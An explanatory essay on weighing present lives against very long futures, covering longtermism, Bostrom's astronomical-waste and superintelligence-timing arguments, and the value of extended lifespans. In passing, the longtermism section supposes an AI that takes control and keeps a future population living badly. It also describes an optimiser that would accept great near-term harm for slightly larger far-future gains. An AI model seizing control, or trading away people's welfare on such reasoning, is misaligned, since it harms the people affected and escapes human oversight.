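# Weighing finite human lives against astronomically long futures

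## What is being compared

Governments, charities and individuals sometimes have to choose between helping people alive now and raising the chance of something good that would last far longer than any human life. How to choose is a question in decision theory, ethics and welfare economics, the branch of economics concerned with when one state of society is better than another. Economists have argued since at least the 1920s about how much the welfare of later generations should count.

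Suppose a government has $1.2 billion to give away. It could buy insecticide-treated bednets for regions with malaria, or it could pay astronomers to find any untracked asteroids more than 10 kilometres across, so that people would have time to deflect one or stock shelters. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimate that bednets save a life for about $4,000, so the nets would save some 300,000 people. For the asteroid search, they cite an estimate of 1 in 150 million for the chance that such an asteroid strikes in the next hundred years. They assume that a strike would wipe out humanity one time in a hundred, and that preparation would cut that risk by a twentieth. Multiplying these gives the search about a 1 in 300 billion chance of saving humanity.

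Humanity's future could last as long as the Earth stays habitable. According to Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, that is roughly another billion years, or about 3,000 times as long as our species has existed. An 80-year life is 8 parts in 100 million of that span.

### Terms

An *optimiser* is any person, institution or program that ranks its options by one quantity, its *objective*, and takes the highest-ranked. A health ministry that funds whatever saves the most years of life per dollar is an optimiser, and years of life saved is its objective. Most real ministries are less strict, but the strict case matters because an optimiser gives everything to the top option, however small its lead. *Near-term welfare* means how well the lives of people alive now go, including how long they last. It may be all, part or none of an objective.

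The *horizon* is the period of future time that an objective covers. If the ministry judges its programmes by their results over 30 years, a life saved in year 31 does not count.

An optimiser usually ranks gambles by their *expected value*. It multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A 1 in 10 chance of saving 50 lives has an expected value of 5 lives.

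A *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that a person dies or a civilisation ends. If it stays constant, the expected time left is 1 divided by the rate. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives the example of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, who die at a rate of about 0.07% a year. Somebody whose risk stayed at that rate indefinitely could expect to live about another 1,400 years.

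A *discount rate* is the yearly rate at which a benefit loses weight because it comes later. At 3%, a benefit next year counts for about 97% as much as the same benefit today, and one 24 years away counts for about half. Discounting is easily confused with hazard because both shrink the later years in a sum, but a hazard rate reflects the chance that those years never arrive, while a discount rate would apply even if they were certain to.

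The *break-even probability* is the probability at which two options have equal expected value. For example, people alive now have about 40 years left on average. In a simple case from his paper, Bostrom supposes that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would either kill everyone at once or deliver medicine good enough to raise life expectancy to 1,400 years. A 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected lifespan of about 40 years, so on these assumptions the gamble raises life expectancy as long as the risk of death is below 97%.

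### Longer lives and more lives

"A benefit lasting a billion years" can mean that one person lives that long, or that 12.5 million people live for 80 years each, one after another. The asteroid search is almost entirely about adding lives, while Bostrom's gamble is about lengthening them.

Writers often switch between the two stakes, partly because the same event could bring both. Bostrom (2003) discussed them in an earlier paper on settling space. For somebody who wants as much welfare as possible, whoever has it, the stake is the vast number of people who might never be born (philosophers know this argument as astronomical waste). If somebody cares only about people already here, the stake is the chance that some of them survive long enough to enjoy "perhaps billions of subjective years". Bostrom concludes that the first person should put safety ahead of speed whenever they conflict, while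 the second has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the deaths from old age that would occur during a delay.

*Life Extension versus Replacement* (Arrhenius, 2008) gives a test case that isolates the difference. In outcome A, five billion people live for 100 years each, and then another five billion do the same. In outcome B, the first five billion live for 200 years each and nobody replaces them. Every year of life is equally good, so both outcomes contain a trillion good years and differ only in how many people live them.

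A and B have the same total welfare, but B has the higher average because each life in it contains twice as much. Arrhenius sets averages aside because adding very bad lives to a population can raise its average. But he thinks a preference for B is widespread, and he looks for a theory that would justify it.

One candidate is critical-level utilitarianism, which the philosopher John Broome has defended. Each life contributes its lifetime welfare minus a fixed amount *k*, the critical level, so a new life improves the outcome only if its welfare is above *k*. If *w* is the welfare of a 100-year life and *n* is five billion, then A is worth 2*n*(*w* − *k*) and B is worth *n*(2*w* − *k*). B is ahead by *nk* only because it has half as many lives from which to subtract *k*.

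That is an odd reason to favour long life. Arrhenius points out that B would still rank above A even if the two had nobody in common, and choosing A would then cut nobody's life short. The subtraction also makes a good life below *k* count as a loss, so adding enough of these lives comes out worse than adding some lives of outright suffering. Arrhenius calls this the Sadistic Conclusion, and it is his main reason for rejecting the theory.

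Comparativism, the other theory he tests, addresses the complaint of the person who dies early. It counts total welfare, then subtracts something for each person who is worse off than she could have been. On this theory B is again better, because the first five billion people each lose a century in A, while the second five billion lose nothing in B, since they never exist.

However, a large enough number of new people can outweigh that advantage. Arrhenius imagines ten people whose long lives are worth 10 units each, 100 in all. In the alternative, their lives are shortened until each is worth only 1 unit, and 200 new people are added at 1 unit each. The original ten then have 10 units of welfare between them, and comparativism deducts a further 90 for what they lost, which makes −80. The newcomers add 200, for a total of 120, so the outcome with short lives ranks higher. More than 180 newcomers,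 or 18 for each original person, are enough for this result. A heavier penalty for harm raises the number needed, but enough newcomers can still outweigh it. An absolute penalty would prevent this, but then sparing one existing person a pinprick could outweigh any improvement, however large, in the lives of people whose existence depends on the choice.

### Who counts

These rankings depend on whether adding a good life to the world makes the world better. On an *impersonal view*, it does, whereas on a *person-affecting view*, outcomes matter only through their effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper describes the person-affecting approach as caring about "making lives good but not about making good lives".

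Arrhenius quotes an argument from Broome that many people find persuasive. If living were better for a person than never having lived, then never having lived would have been worse for her. But if she had never lived, there would have been no "her" for it to be worse for.

The comparison between fewer and more lives depends almost completely on this dispute. The dispute matters little when comparing a shorter life with a longer one, because the person exists either way and her extra years count on both views. The remaining question is how much those years are worth.

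Although many people will exist in the future whatever anybody does now, who they are depends on present choices. *Person affecting views may be dominated* (2019) explains that almost any act soon changes the genetic makeup of later births through small knock-on effects, and so changes who is born. Within a few generations, people who would exist on every option become very scarce. The philosopher Michael Plant concludes from this that, roughly speaking, the well-being of future beings does not count on a person-affecting view.

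Greaves and MacAskill grant that, in the spirit of person-affecting views, extinction is in itself at worst neutral, because it leaves no missing future people to be worse off, though it can still be terrible for those it kills. They add that some far-future benefits do not rely on adding people. If a large population is going to exist either way, an act might make the lives in it better, and many person-affecting theories can count that as an improvement. On the narrowest versions, however, two outcomes with different people in them cannot be compared.

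The choice of view can change a single author's conclusions. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that standard utilitarians should put reducing existential risk first, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. In his 2026 paper, he adopts the person-affecting perspective, leaves the impersonal one for later work, and concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Haggstrom notes in *Full speed ahead* that this focus on people alive today is uncharacteristic of Bostrom.

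### Five factors

The value of an act that secures some lasting good can be written as a product:

value of the act = value per year × length × weight given to time × probability × difference the act makes

Value per year is the amount of good in each year, taking into account how many people enjoy it. Length is the number of years the good lasts. The weight given to time is the average weight, between 0 and 1, that the objective attaches to those years, and it equals 1 if there is no discounting. Probability is the chance that a situation arises in which the act could matter. The difference the act makes is the share of the good that would be lost in that situation without the act.

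Versions of this product with fewer factors are common. Reason's *Radical Life Extension and the Problem of Malthusian Hells* reports one that Russell Blackford used to examine Peter Singer's thought experiment about a drug that slows ageing. It multiplies 4.5 units of happiness a year by 150 years and 1 billion people to get 675 billion units. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, draws the value of humanity at each moment as a curve over time. The value of the whole future is the area under the curve, which equals average value per year times duration, and the value of an act is the area between the curve with the act and the curve without it. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, use value per year, length, and how far the result depends on the agent's choice. Because an objective may discount later value and outcomes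 are uncertain, the product also needs a weight for time and a probability.

Writing value this way excludes some theories because, as Ord notes, it requires value to have dates so that it can be added up year by year. Total and critical-level views meet this requirement, but a view that values the average welfare of everyone who will ever live does not. Arrhenius mentions that goods such as accomplishment or posthumous fame are also hard to fit, since they may improve a life without belonging to any particular year of it.

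This comparison of the government's two options uses Greaves and MacAskill's figures and three simplifying assumptions: each person the nets save gains 60 years of life, the world's population stays at 8 billion, and nothing else ends humanity during the billion years.

| Factor | Bednets | Asteroid search |
|---|---|---|
| Value per year | 300,000 life-years | 8 billion life-years |
| Length | 60 years | 1 billion years |
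| Weight given to time | 1 | 1 |
| Probability | about 1 | 1 in 15 billion |
| Difference the act makes | 1 (the $4,000 price counts only deaths that the nets prevent) | 1/20 |
| Product | 18 million life-years | about 27 million life-years |

The two products are surprisingly close. The estimates imply a probability of 1 in 300 billion, and the search would match the nets at about 1 in 440 billion.

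Changing a single assumption can make the two estimates very different. On a person-affecting view, the search protects only the remaining years of people now alive. Eight billion people with 40 years left each, multiplied by a 1 in 300 billion chance, comes to roughly one life-year, compared with 18 million for the nets. Keeping the impersonal view but applying a 3% discount rate reduces the search to about the same figure, while only about halving the value of the nets. Other assumptions increase the search's value. Ord suggests that descendants who moved to other stars could last at least a thousand times as long as the Earth stays habitable, which would multiply the search's product by a thousand even without population growth. An error in any one factor changes the product in proportion, so each has to be examined in turn.

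## The calculation that makes the present look negligible

The asteroid search and the bednets came out close because the search protected a single planet with a constant population. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered the far larger number of people who could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He argued that humanity loses trillions of possible lives for each second it delays settling the supercluster.

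### Lives lost per second

Bostrom made one estimate for biological people and another for minds that run on computers.

| | Biological people | Digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the supercluster | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| People per star at any one time | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁵ |
| People in the supercluster at any one time | 10²³ | 10³⁸ |
| Lives lost per century of delay | 10²³ | 10³⁸ |
| Lives lost per second of delay | over 10¹³ | about 10²⁹ |

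The last two rows use an assumed lifespan of one century. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so dividing lives per century by 3 billion gives lives per second.

The number of stars is a rough estimate, and the figure of 10 billion people per star assumes an Earth's worth of people at every star. Suitable planets are probably scarcer. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate of well over 250 million rocky planets at a habitable distance from their suns in the Milky Way, which has over 100 billion stars, or roughly one such planet for every 400 stars. If people could live only on these planets, the loss would fall to about 80 billion lives per second, still ten times the world's present population.

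To estimate how many digital minds a star could support, Bostrom divides the 10⁴² operations per second that engineers might one day get from its energy by the 10¹⁷ or fewer that he attributes to a human brain. He assumes molecular nanotechnology and a computer the size of a planet for the first number. The comparison with a brain is relevant only if simulating one creates a person who has experiences. Bostrom calls this estimate conservative in one respect, because other writers had at least outlined the machinery. He sets aside a larger estimate, 10⁴⁶ lives per century, because no known technology comes anywhere near what it requires.

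Both columns also assume that the lives would be worth living. Bostrom thinks this is a modest assumption, since most people suppose that present lives are worth living and a civilisation able to settle galaxies could probably make lives at least as good. He also assumes that a life does not count for less if it comes later or if many others exist, although he thinks his conclusion would hold even with some discounting.

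The calculation also assumes, less obviously, that the future's end date is fixed, because only then does a late start shorten the future. Bostrom has a physical reason to expect this, since stars burn their fuel whether or not anybody uses the energy. In the 2019 version of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill ask what humanity would gain from reaching every stage of progress one year sooner. If the end date is fixed, humanity gains a year in its final state and gives up a year like the present. But if progress eventually causes the end, the end also comes a year sooner, and humanity only loses a year like the present. In that case, humanity would lose nothing from a delay.

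The value lost through delay also depends on how much better the final state is than today. Greaves and MacAskill expect well-being to level off within a few thousand years if the population stays about the same size and people's capacity for well-being does not change. In that case, reaching that level a year earlier gains relatively little. If the final state instead has 10¹⁷ people with lives ten times as good as ours, one extra year of it is worth more than 100,000 times as much as the whole lives of everybody alive today combined.

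### Trading delay against risk

Bostrom argues that utilitarians should put safety before speed, even though each second of delay loses trillions of lives, because a delay loses only a small part of the future while a catastrophe loses all of it. He estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years.

The estimate is easy to reconstruct. Suppose that a settled supercluster would contain value *v* per year for *L* years, and that humanity has a probability *P* of surviving to settle it. The expected value is then *PvL*. Now suppose that more caution would raise the probability by *p* but delay settlement by *d* years. The expected value becomes (*P* + *p*)*v*(*L* − *d*). The two are equal when

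*d* = *pL* / (*P* + *p*)

Since *P* + *p* cannot be more than 1, the delay worth accepting is at least *p* times *L*. If *L* is a billion years and *p* is one percentage point, that is at least 10 million years. If humanity's initial chance of surviving was 50%, the same percentage point would justify a delay of almost 20 million years.

The value per year, *v*, cancels out, so rejecting digital minds or finding 10 billion people per star absurd is not yet a reason to reject the trade. The argument for the trade requires only that the future be very long, have a fixed end and be much better than the present.

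The same formula gives the loss from a delay. Each year of delay loses a share 1/*L* of the future, or one part in a billion, so a ten-year delay loses one part in 100 million. The delay would be worth accepting if it reduced existential risk by more than that. Nobody can measure existential risk that finely, so in practice the only question is whether the delay makes humanity safer.

A delay might also make humanity less safe, since people confined to one planet may face greater hazards than a civilisation spread over many. An added risk of more than about one in a billion per year would do more harm than the lost time. So the calculation shows that safety matters more than speed, but it doesn't follow that going slower is safer.

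### Deaths during the delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or about 620 million over a ten-year delay. Only the deaths that the delayed technology would have prevented count against the delay, but even including all 620 million would hardly change the result.

If each of these 620 million people would otherwise have lived for the full billion years, together they would lose about 6 × 10¹⁷ years of life. The biological estimate is 10²³ people in the supercluster for a billion years, or 10³² years of life. The deaths therefore remove about 6 parts in 10¹⁵ of the future. That is less than a millionth of the loss from the delay, which was only one part in 100 million.

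Even this probably overstates their weight. If the supercluster can support only a fixed number of people, each person who survives takes a place that somebody new would have filled, so the total is the same either way. This is Arrhenius's comparison between longer lives and replacement on a much larger scale. Deaths change the total only if they reduce the number of good years lived overall.

The formula has no term for these deaths, because it multiplies a value per year by a number of years, regardless of whose years they are. A total utilitarian can reply that this is no error, since she gives the 620 million people the same weight as everyone else and future people vastly outnumber them. Someone who thinks death harms the person who dies in a way that no new life makes up for will want a different objective.

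### If only existing people count

Bostrom also considers the person-affecting view, first assuming that nobody alive when he wrote had a realistic chance of living to see space settled. Extinction would then take about 40 years from each of roughly 6 billion people, or 240 billion years of life. He considers this loss similar in scale to the harm from poverty, hunger and disease. A person-affecting utilitarian should therefore treat existential risk as very important, but should work on it only if that is where she can do the most good.

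He then argues that the supposition is too confident. Medicine might learn to stop ageing within the lifetime of some people now alive, and he thinks technological forecasts have too poor a record to justify putting the chance below, say, 1%. If those people then lived for a billion years, a 1% chance would be worth 10 million years to each of them in expectation, or 250,000 times the 40 years they could otherwise expect. The present again becomes negligible, even when only people who already exist are counted.

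That result requires each extra year to be worth about as much as the one before. Bostrom acknowledges that money does less and less for people once they have met their basic needs, and that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people of much more modest means. But he thinks advanced technology might provide new ways to turn resources into well-being, and that it is "by no means clear" that longer life and greater mental powers must bring sharply diminishing returns. He leaves the question open, so his conclusion is conditional.

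If the condition holds, delay becomes much harder to justify. Of the 8 billion people alive today, somewhat under 8% would die during a ten-year delay and miss the benefit. To make up for that, the delay would have to raise humanity's chance of survival by about 8% of its starting value, for example from 50% to 54%. On the impersonal view, an increase of one part in 100 million was enough. Bostrom models this tradeoff between speed and safety in detail in his 2026 paper.

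### The argument for strong longtermism

*Strong longtermism* is the claim that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important choices today. Greaves and MacAskill defend it for societies and individuals deciding how to spend money, and for individuals choosing a career. They try not to rely on space settlement, and they consider ways of improving the future besides preventing extinction.

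The 2019 version has the simplest statement of the argument. Divide the future into a short run of *t* years and a long run that lasts until year *T*. When comparing two acts, let Δ*S* be the average yearly difference in expected value between them during the short run, and Δ*L* the average yearly difference during the long run. The total difference is

*t* × Δ*S* + (*T* − *t*) × Δ*L*

Suppose the short run is a century and civilisation has a 1% chance of lasting a billion years with a constant population. Its expected length is then about 10 million years, or 100,000 centuries. The long run matters more if an act's effect on it per year is more than 1/100,000 of the best available effect per year on the short run. Greaves and MacAskill call this threshold "a very low bar".

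They also give a reason to expect that some acts clear it. Most governments, firms and donors care more about the near future than the far future, and people generally start by funding the projects they consider best. The best opportunities to help people soon are therefore more likely to be funded already, while some of the best opportunities to improve the far future may still be unfunded.

Neither point shows that anybody can affect the far future, so they look for acts whose results would last. Suppose the world might soon settle into one of several conditions that tend to persist, some much better than others. An act that changes the chances of reaching a good one will have effects that last as long as the condition does. Extinction is the clearest example of such a condition. The 2019 version also discusses climate change and the founding of a world government, while the 2021 version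 concentrates on extinction and artificial superintelligence. An AI that took control, or that enforced a dictator's ideology, could keep a large future population living badly for as long as civilisation lasts.

Greaves and MacAskill then estimate how many lives, or the equivalent in value, $100 would save if spent in various ways. They use three figures for the expected number of future lives. The lowest is 10¹⁴, which is how many people would live if humanity stayed on Earth for about a million years with 10 billion people per century. They believe any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴.

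| $100 spent on | 10¹⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10²⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-term lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Asteroid detection | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Pandemic prevention | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

On the lowest estimate, bednets beat asteroid detection easily and pandemic prevention narrowly. Only AI safety beats bednets, and it has the weakest evidence of the four. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence for it. They assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, which is below the 1–10% experts tend to give, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent one in a hundred of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur.

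The higher estimates come almost entirely from very large futures that may be very unlikely. A 0.01% chance of settling the Milky Way with biological people adds 10³² expected lives, so the probabilities of smaller futures barely affect the total. One of the main disputes about the argument is whether such small probabilities should carry so much weight.

### How much is left for the present to decide

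If the far-future benefits are large enough, the near future can affect an optimiser's choice only slightly. Suppose the best option for the far future is worth 10 units there and does no harm in the near future, and no option is worth more than 1 unit in the near future. Any option that beats this one overall must then be worth at least 9 units in the far future, because the near future can add no more than 1. In general, if the best far-future benefit is *R* times as large as the best near-term benefit, the optimiser will never give up more than 1/*R* of it to help people now.

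With 10²⁴ future lives, the table puts AI safety 40 trillion times ahead of bednets. An optimiser using those figures would give up at most one part in 40 trillion of the far-future benefit, no matter how much near-term good it could do in exchange.

In 2019, Greaves and MacAskill wrote that when evaluating actions, we can at first often "simply ignore all the effects contained in the first 100 (or even 1000) years". They added that short-run effects "act as little more than tie-breakers".

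Critics have focused on this passage. The introduction to the podcast episode *against longtermism* summarises the view as the claim that we should simply ignore the consequences of our actions over the next 100 to 1,000 years. This overstates the original, which qualifies the claim with "often" and "in the first instance". But the original still ranks a thousand years of human welfare below everything after it.

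When the Global Priorities Institute (2021) announced the new version, it listed a revised definition among the main changes. The new definition makes two claims about the most important decisions people face today: every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and it does much more good in the far future than in the near future. Greaves and MacAskill now draw the line between the near and far future at "say, 100 years", and the definition no longer mentions ignoring anything or breaking ties. They add that they are only making a comparison and do not think near-future benefits are small in absolute terms.

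Much of the substance remains, however. They still say that where the first part holds, one can find the near-best options by initially considering only far-future effects. An optimiser that followed the 2021 version would therefore rank most options as it would have under the 2019 version. The argument later became a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025). In another chapter, *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney quote the thesis from a 2023 text of the paper, and the quoted sentence matches the 2021 version word for word.

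The 2021 version also gives people alive now some protection, because its main comparison includes only far-future benefits that are available without net harm in the near future. Greaves and MacAskill see no problem with this restriction, since their examples do not involve such harm. But an optimiser that simply maximised expected value would ignore it and accept great near-term harm for a slightly larger far-future gain.

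A separate argument concerns what people ought to do rather than which options are best. According to the Global Priorities Institute summary, it applies when some actions have much better effects than all others, place a comparatively small burden on the person, and violate no serious moral constraint. Donating to prevent pandemics meets these conditions. A plan that sacrificed people alive now might not, in which case the argument would not require anyone to carry it out.

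The conclusion also depends on how much money already goes to long-term causes. Greaves and MacAskill say they are unsure whether strong longtermism would still hold if 10% of the world's income already went to the best of them. Greaves and Tarsney distinguish the minimal longtermism that the standard arguments establish from a more expansive kind. David Thorstad thinks that options with long-term benefits large enough to outweigh everything else are rare, and that strong longtermism often fails for someone choosing within one area, such as a particular field of policy.

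### Share of value and difference made

*strong longtermism is simply correct*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues directly from the size of the future to the importance of affecting it. It calls the case "very simple": the future could contain 10⁵⁸ people or more, and what we do today has some chance of affecting it. A commenter objected that knowing valuable actions exist is not enough to recommend a particular one, because that requires an estimate of the action's expected value, including the error in the estimate.

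The objection is correct, because a decision depends on the differences between options. If every option leaves a period the same, that period is irrelevant to the choice, even if it contains almost all the value there will ever be.

Greaves and MacAskill compare humanity to a teenager whose choice of what to study matters mainly because of how it will affect the rest of her life. Her choice of lunch matters much less because it almost certainly will not affect her later years. If she has 60 years to live, today is about one part in 22,000 of her remaining life whichever choice she is making, so the size of that share cannot explain why one matters so much more than the other.

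The formula with Δ*S* and Δ*L* has the same feature. Making *T* larger increases the number of years by which Δ*L* is multiplied, but it does not determine how large Δ*L* is. If the effect of an act halves every 30 years, about 90% of its value comes in the first century, even if civilisation lasts forever. Effects might fade fast enough for the near future to dominate, a possibility Greaves and MacAskill call the *washing-out hypothesis*. In 2019 they considered it the most serious objection to their view.

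Suppose a government can either save 1,000 people now or raise the probability that 10¹⁶ future people will live. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom gave 10¹⁶ lives as a conservative estimate of the expected loss from an existential catastrophe. The second option has the higher expected value if it raises the probability by more than 1,000 divided by 10¹⁶, which is 10⁻¹³, or 1 in 10 trillion.

But the government has to know that the probability would go up. Suppose the second option would change it by 1 in 10 million, a million times the break-even amount, but is equally likely to raise or lower it. The option could then gain or lose a billion expected lives, so its expected value is zero. The government should therefore save the 1,000 people, even though the people alive today are less than a millionth of everyone whose life is at stake.

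This works only if an increase and a decrease are almost exactly equally likely. If the chance of an increase were 50.0001% instead of 50%, the expected gain would be 2,000 lives, and the government should choose the future. So besides saying that the effects are hard to predict, a sceptic needs a reason to treat the two as equally likely, or a reason not to act on such a slight difference.

Greaves and MacAskill accept that the effects cancel in some cases. Going shopping on Tuesday instead of Wednesday may change who is born centuries from now, but nobody has reason to expect the change to be for better or worse. They therefore think one can decide when to shop by looking at the foreseeable effects.

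They argue that spending on safety is different because it has an intended effect and some chance of achieving it. Funding research on AI safety might backfire, but they think it would be "overly pessimistic" to insist that it is no more likely to succeed than to do harm. The case is clearer for asteroids, since it is hard to see how tracking them would make a fatal collision more likely.

Greaves and MacAskill's table counts only the near-term benefits of bednets, although saving 300,000 people would also change the far future in ways nobody can foresee. They say that distributing bednets could even be the best way to improve the far future, though they think this unlikely. If an optimiser can predict that the asteroid search will improve the far future but can't tell whether bednets will, it may have reason to prefer the search. If it is choosing between two health programmes and can't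 tell whether either will improve the far future, it should choose the one that does more good now, even if its objective weights future and present lives equally.

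## How much a longer life is worth

The calculations so far count every year of a person's life equally, whether it is the thirtieth or the three-thousandth. This matters little when comparing bednets with an asteroid search, because almost everyone saved by either would live an ordinary lifespan, but it matters a lot when the benefit is a far longer life for someone who already exists.

### Forty years against 1,400

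Bostrom's simplest case compares the 40 years people now have left with a gamble between immediate death and a life expectancy of 1,400 years. The 40 is roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and the world's median age, a little over 30. The 1,400 assumes a constant death rate of 0.07% a year, taken from the range of 0.05% to 0.08% for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that rate, about half of people would die within 970 years, while a few would live for many thousands.

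If *x* is the probability of dying at once, the gamble increases expected years when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

so *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The limit hardly changes if the 1,400-year figure is somewhat wrong. A yearly death rate of 0.08% gives 1,250 years and still a limit of about 97%, and a rate of 0.05% gives 2,000 years and a limit of 98%. If every year after the gamble were twice as good as a year now, the limit would rise only to 98.6%. But if medicine added just 20 years, so that people could expect 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 33%.

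### Changing the value curve

The 97% limit assumes that 1,400 years are worth 35 times as much as 40. Bostrom doubts that most people value their lives this way. He thinks few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, even if winning also brought $10,000 or an extra year. Somebody who valued years in proportion to their number would be indifferent to the toss without a bonus, so the extra year would make her accept.

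Economists often model this reluctance by raising the number of years to a power below 1, so that each year adds less than the one before. From research in health economics, Bostrom takes a power of 0.74, which corresponds to a curvature of 0.26 (1 minus the power). The gamble is then worth taking when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400^0.74 > 40^0.74

Dividing both sides by 1,400^0.74 gives *x* < 1 − (40/1,400)^0.74. The last term is about 0.07, so the limit is about 93%. On this curve, 1,400 years are worth only 14 times as much as 40, but that is still enough to justify a very high risk. Bostrom reports that estimates of the power typically fall between 0.65 and 0.85, which would put the limit between 90% and 95%.

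These limits show the effect of the curve alone. In his own calculations, Bostrom applies the power to lifespans he has already discounted and adjusted for quality. Using it for 1,400 years is also an extrapolation, since nobody has ever had to decide how much centuries of extra life would be worth to them.

A curve can also have a ceiling that it approaches but never reaches, which makes it a case of *bounded utility*. One example is

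value of *T* years = 1 − exp(−*T*/40)

The first 40 years bring a person 63% of the way to the ceiling of 1, and each further 40 years covers 63% of the remaining distance. Suppose she would live for 40 years without the gamble and 1,400 if she won it. The first life is worth 1 − exp(−1), or 0.632, and the second is worth 1 − exp(−35), which is almost exactly 1. The gamble is worth taking when (1 − *x*) × 1 > 0.632, so *x* must be below about 37%.

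That limit assumes people live exactly 40 or 1,400 years. If those numbers are averages and people face a constant risk of death, the same curve gives a limit of about 49%, because a person with this curve values an uncertain 40 years less than a certain 40. With the power curve, the limit is 93% in both cases.

The next table assumes fixed lifespans and a person with 40 years left. The middle columns show the highest risk of immediate death she should accept for a longer life, and the last column shows how long that life must be to justify a 50% risk.

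| Value of *T* years | Limit for 60 years | Limit for 1,400 years | Limit for a billion years | Life that justifies a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T* | 33% | 97% | 99.999996% | 80 years |
| *T*^0.74 | 26% | 93% | 99.9997% | 102 years |
| 1 − exp(−*T*/40) | 19% | 37% | 37% | None is long enough |

The choice of curve makes a modest difference for a 20-year extension. For longer extensions, the power curve keeps rising, so a long enough life can justify almost any risk, while the bounded curve soon levels off. Someone with either curve would refuse Bostrom's coin toss, so refusing it is weak evidence about which curve a person has. Asking whether any length of life would persuade them to take a 50% risk would reveal more.

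The 37% limit also depends on the bounded curve's scale of 40 years, which was chosen only as an illustration. Bostrom tests a similar curve with a scale of about 250 discounted, quality-adjusted years. Applied to plain years, that scale would raise the limit to 85%. He adds that researchers have fitted both kinds of curve to people's answers about length of life, and that power curves usually fit better.

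A low ceiling also has odd results. On the 40-year scale, a life of 200 years is worth more than 99% of the maximum. Somebody with a 99% chance of living 1,400 healthy years and a 1% chance of dying today should then give up 1,200 of those years to remove the risk. Few people would think that reasonable if the later centuries were as good as the first.

### Haydn and the oyster

Length and quality can also conflict. The philosopher Roger Crisp, in a 1997 book on John Stuart Mill, imagines a soul in heaven choosing between two lives. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will write wonderful music, enjoy success and friendship, and die at 77. The other is the life of an oyster, which will feel only mild pleasure, like that of floating drunk in a warm bath. The soul asks for Haydn's life. The angel in charge, who has had trouble giving away the oyster's life, offers to make it as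 long as the soul likes.

If a life's value is its quality times its length, the soul should accept the oyster's life once it is long enough. *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32*, a blog post that defends choosing the oyster, assigns Haydn 100,000 units of well-being a day and the oyster 0.1. Each of Haydn's days is then worth a million of the oyster's, so the oyster needs 77 million years to exceed the total well-being of Haydn's 77.

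This kind of comparison is older than Crisp's story. In *Value Superiority*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) cite a 1927 work by the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart as an early source for a version with many people in place of one long life. Derek Parfit later named it the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better.

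In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, first published in 1986, Parfit (2004) also considers the choice within a single life, comparing a Century of Ecstasy with a Drab Eternity. The first is 100 years of extremely high quality. The second lasts forever and contains nothing bad, but its only pleasures are muzak and potatoes. If a drab day had a thousandth of the value of an ecstatic one, the Drab Eternity would match the Century's total value after 100,000 years. Parfit accepts that each drab day would be worth living but denies that any number of them could be as good for him as the Century.

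Arrhenius and Rabinowicz distinguish two forms of this claim. One good is *strongly superior* to another if any amount of the first is better than any amount of the second, and *weakly superior* if some amount of the first is better than any amount of the second. Philosophers often call such rankings lexical because they work like alphabetical order, in which a word starting with A comes before any word starting with B, whatever letters follow.

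Strong superiority is hard to believe about lengths of life, since it implies that a minute as Haydn is better than a million years as the oyster. Weak superiority is more plausible. James Griffin, whom Arrhenius and Rabinowicz discuss, suggests that fifty years with good relationships, understanding, beauty and accomplishment may be better than any number of years with only slightly more pleasure than pain.

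In most everyday choices, though, extra time can make up for a less preferred option. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz imagine someone who prefers a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen but would switch if the Copenhagen trip were a few days longer. Believers in superiority have to explain why adding years to the oyster's life is different from adding days to the Copenhagen trip.

### The sequence argument

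The main argument against superiority connects the two lives by a series of small steps. The blog post starts with Haydn's 77 years at 100,000 units a day. A life of 87 years at 95,000 units seems better, and each of the next lives seems better than the one before it: 150 years at 90,000, 300 years at 85,000, and 700 years at 80,000. The series eventually reaches the oyster's very long life at 0.1 units a day. If each life is better than the one before, and "better than" carries over from step to step, then the oyster's life is better than Haydn's.

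Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove a general result about such chains. If, at every step, enough of the slightly worse good could match any amount of the better one, then some amount of the second good would match Haydn's 77 years, some amount of the third would match that amount of the second, and so on down to the oyster. So anyone who thinks no oyster life is as good as Haydn's has to think that, at some step, some amount of one good is better than any amount of the next, even though the next is only slightly worse.

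Parfit saw this difficulty in his own view. Haydn's music is nearly as good as Mozart's, other music is nearly as good as Haydn's, and so on down to muzak, with no obvious gap, even though Mozart and muzak may seem to belong to different categories. He thought it might be hard to defend the claim that the best things are worth more than any amount of things nearly as good. He said the same of relationships and most other things that make life worth living.

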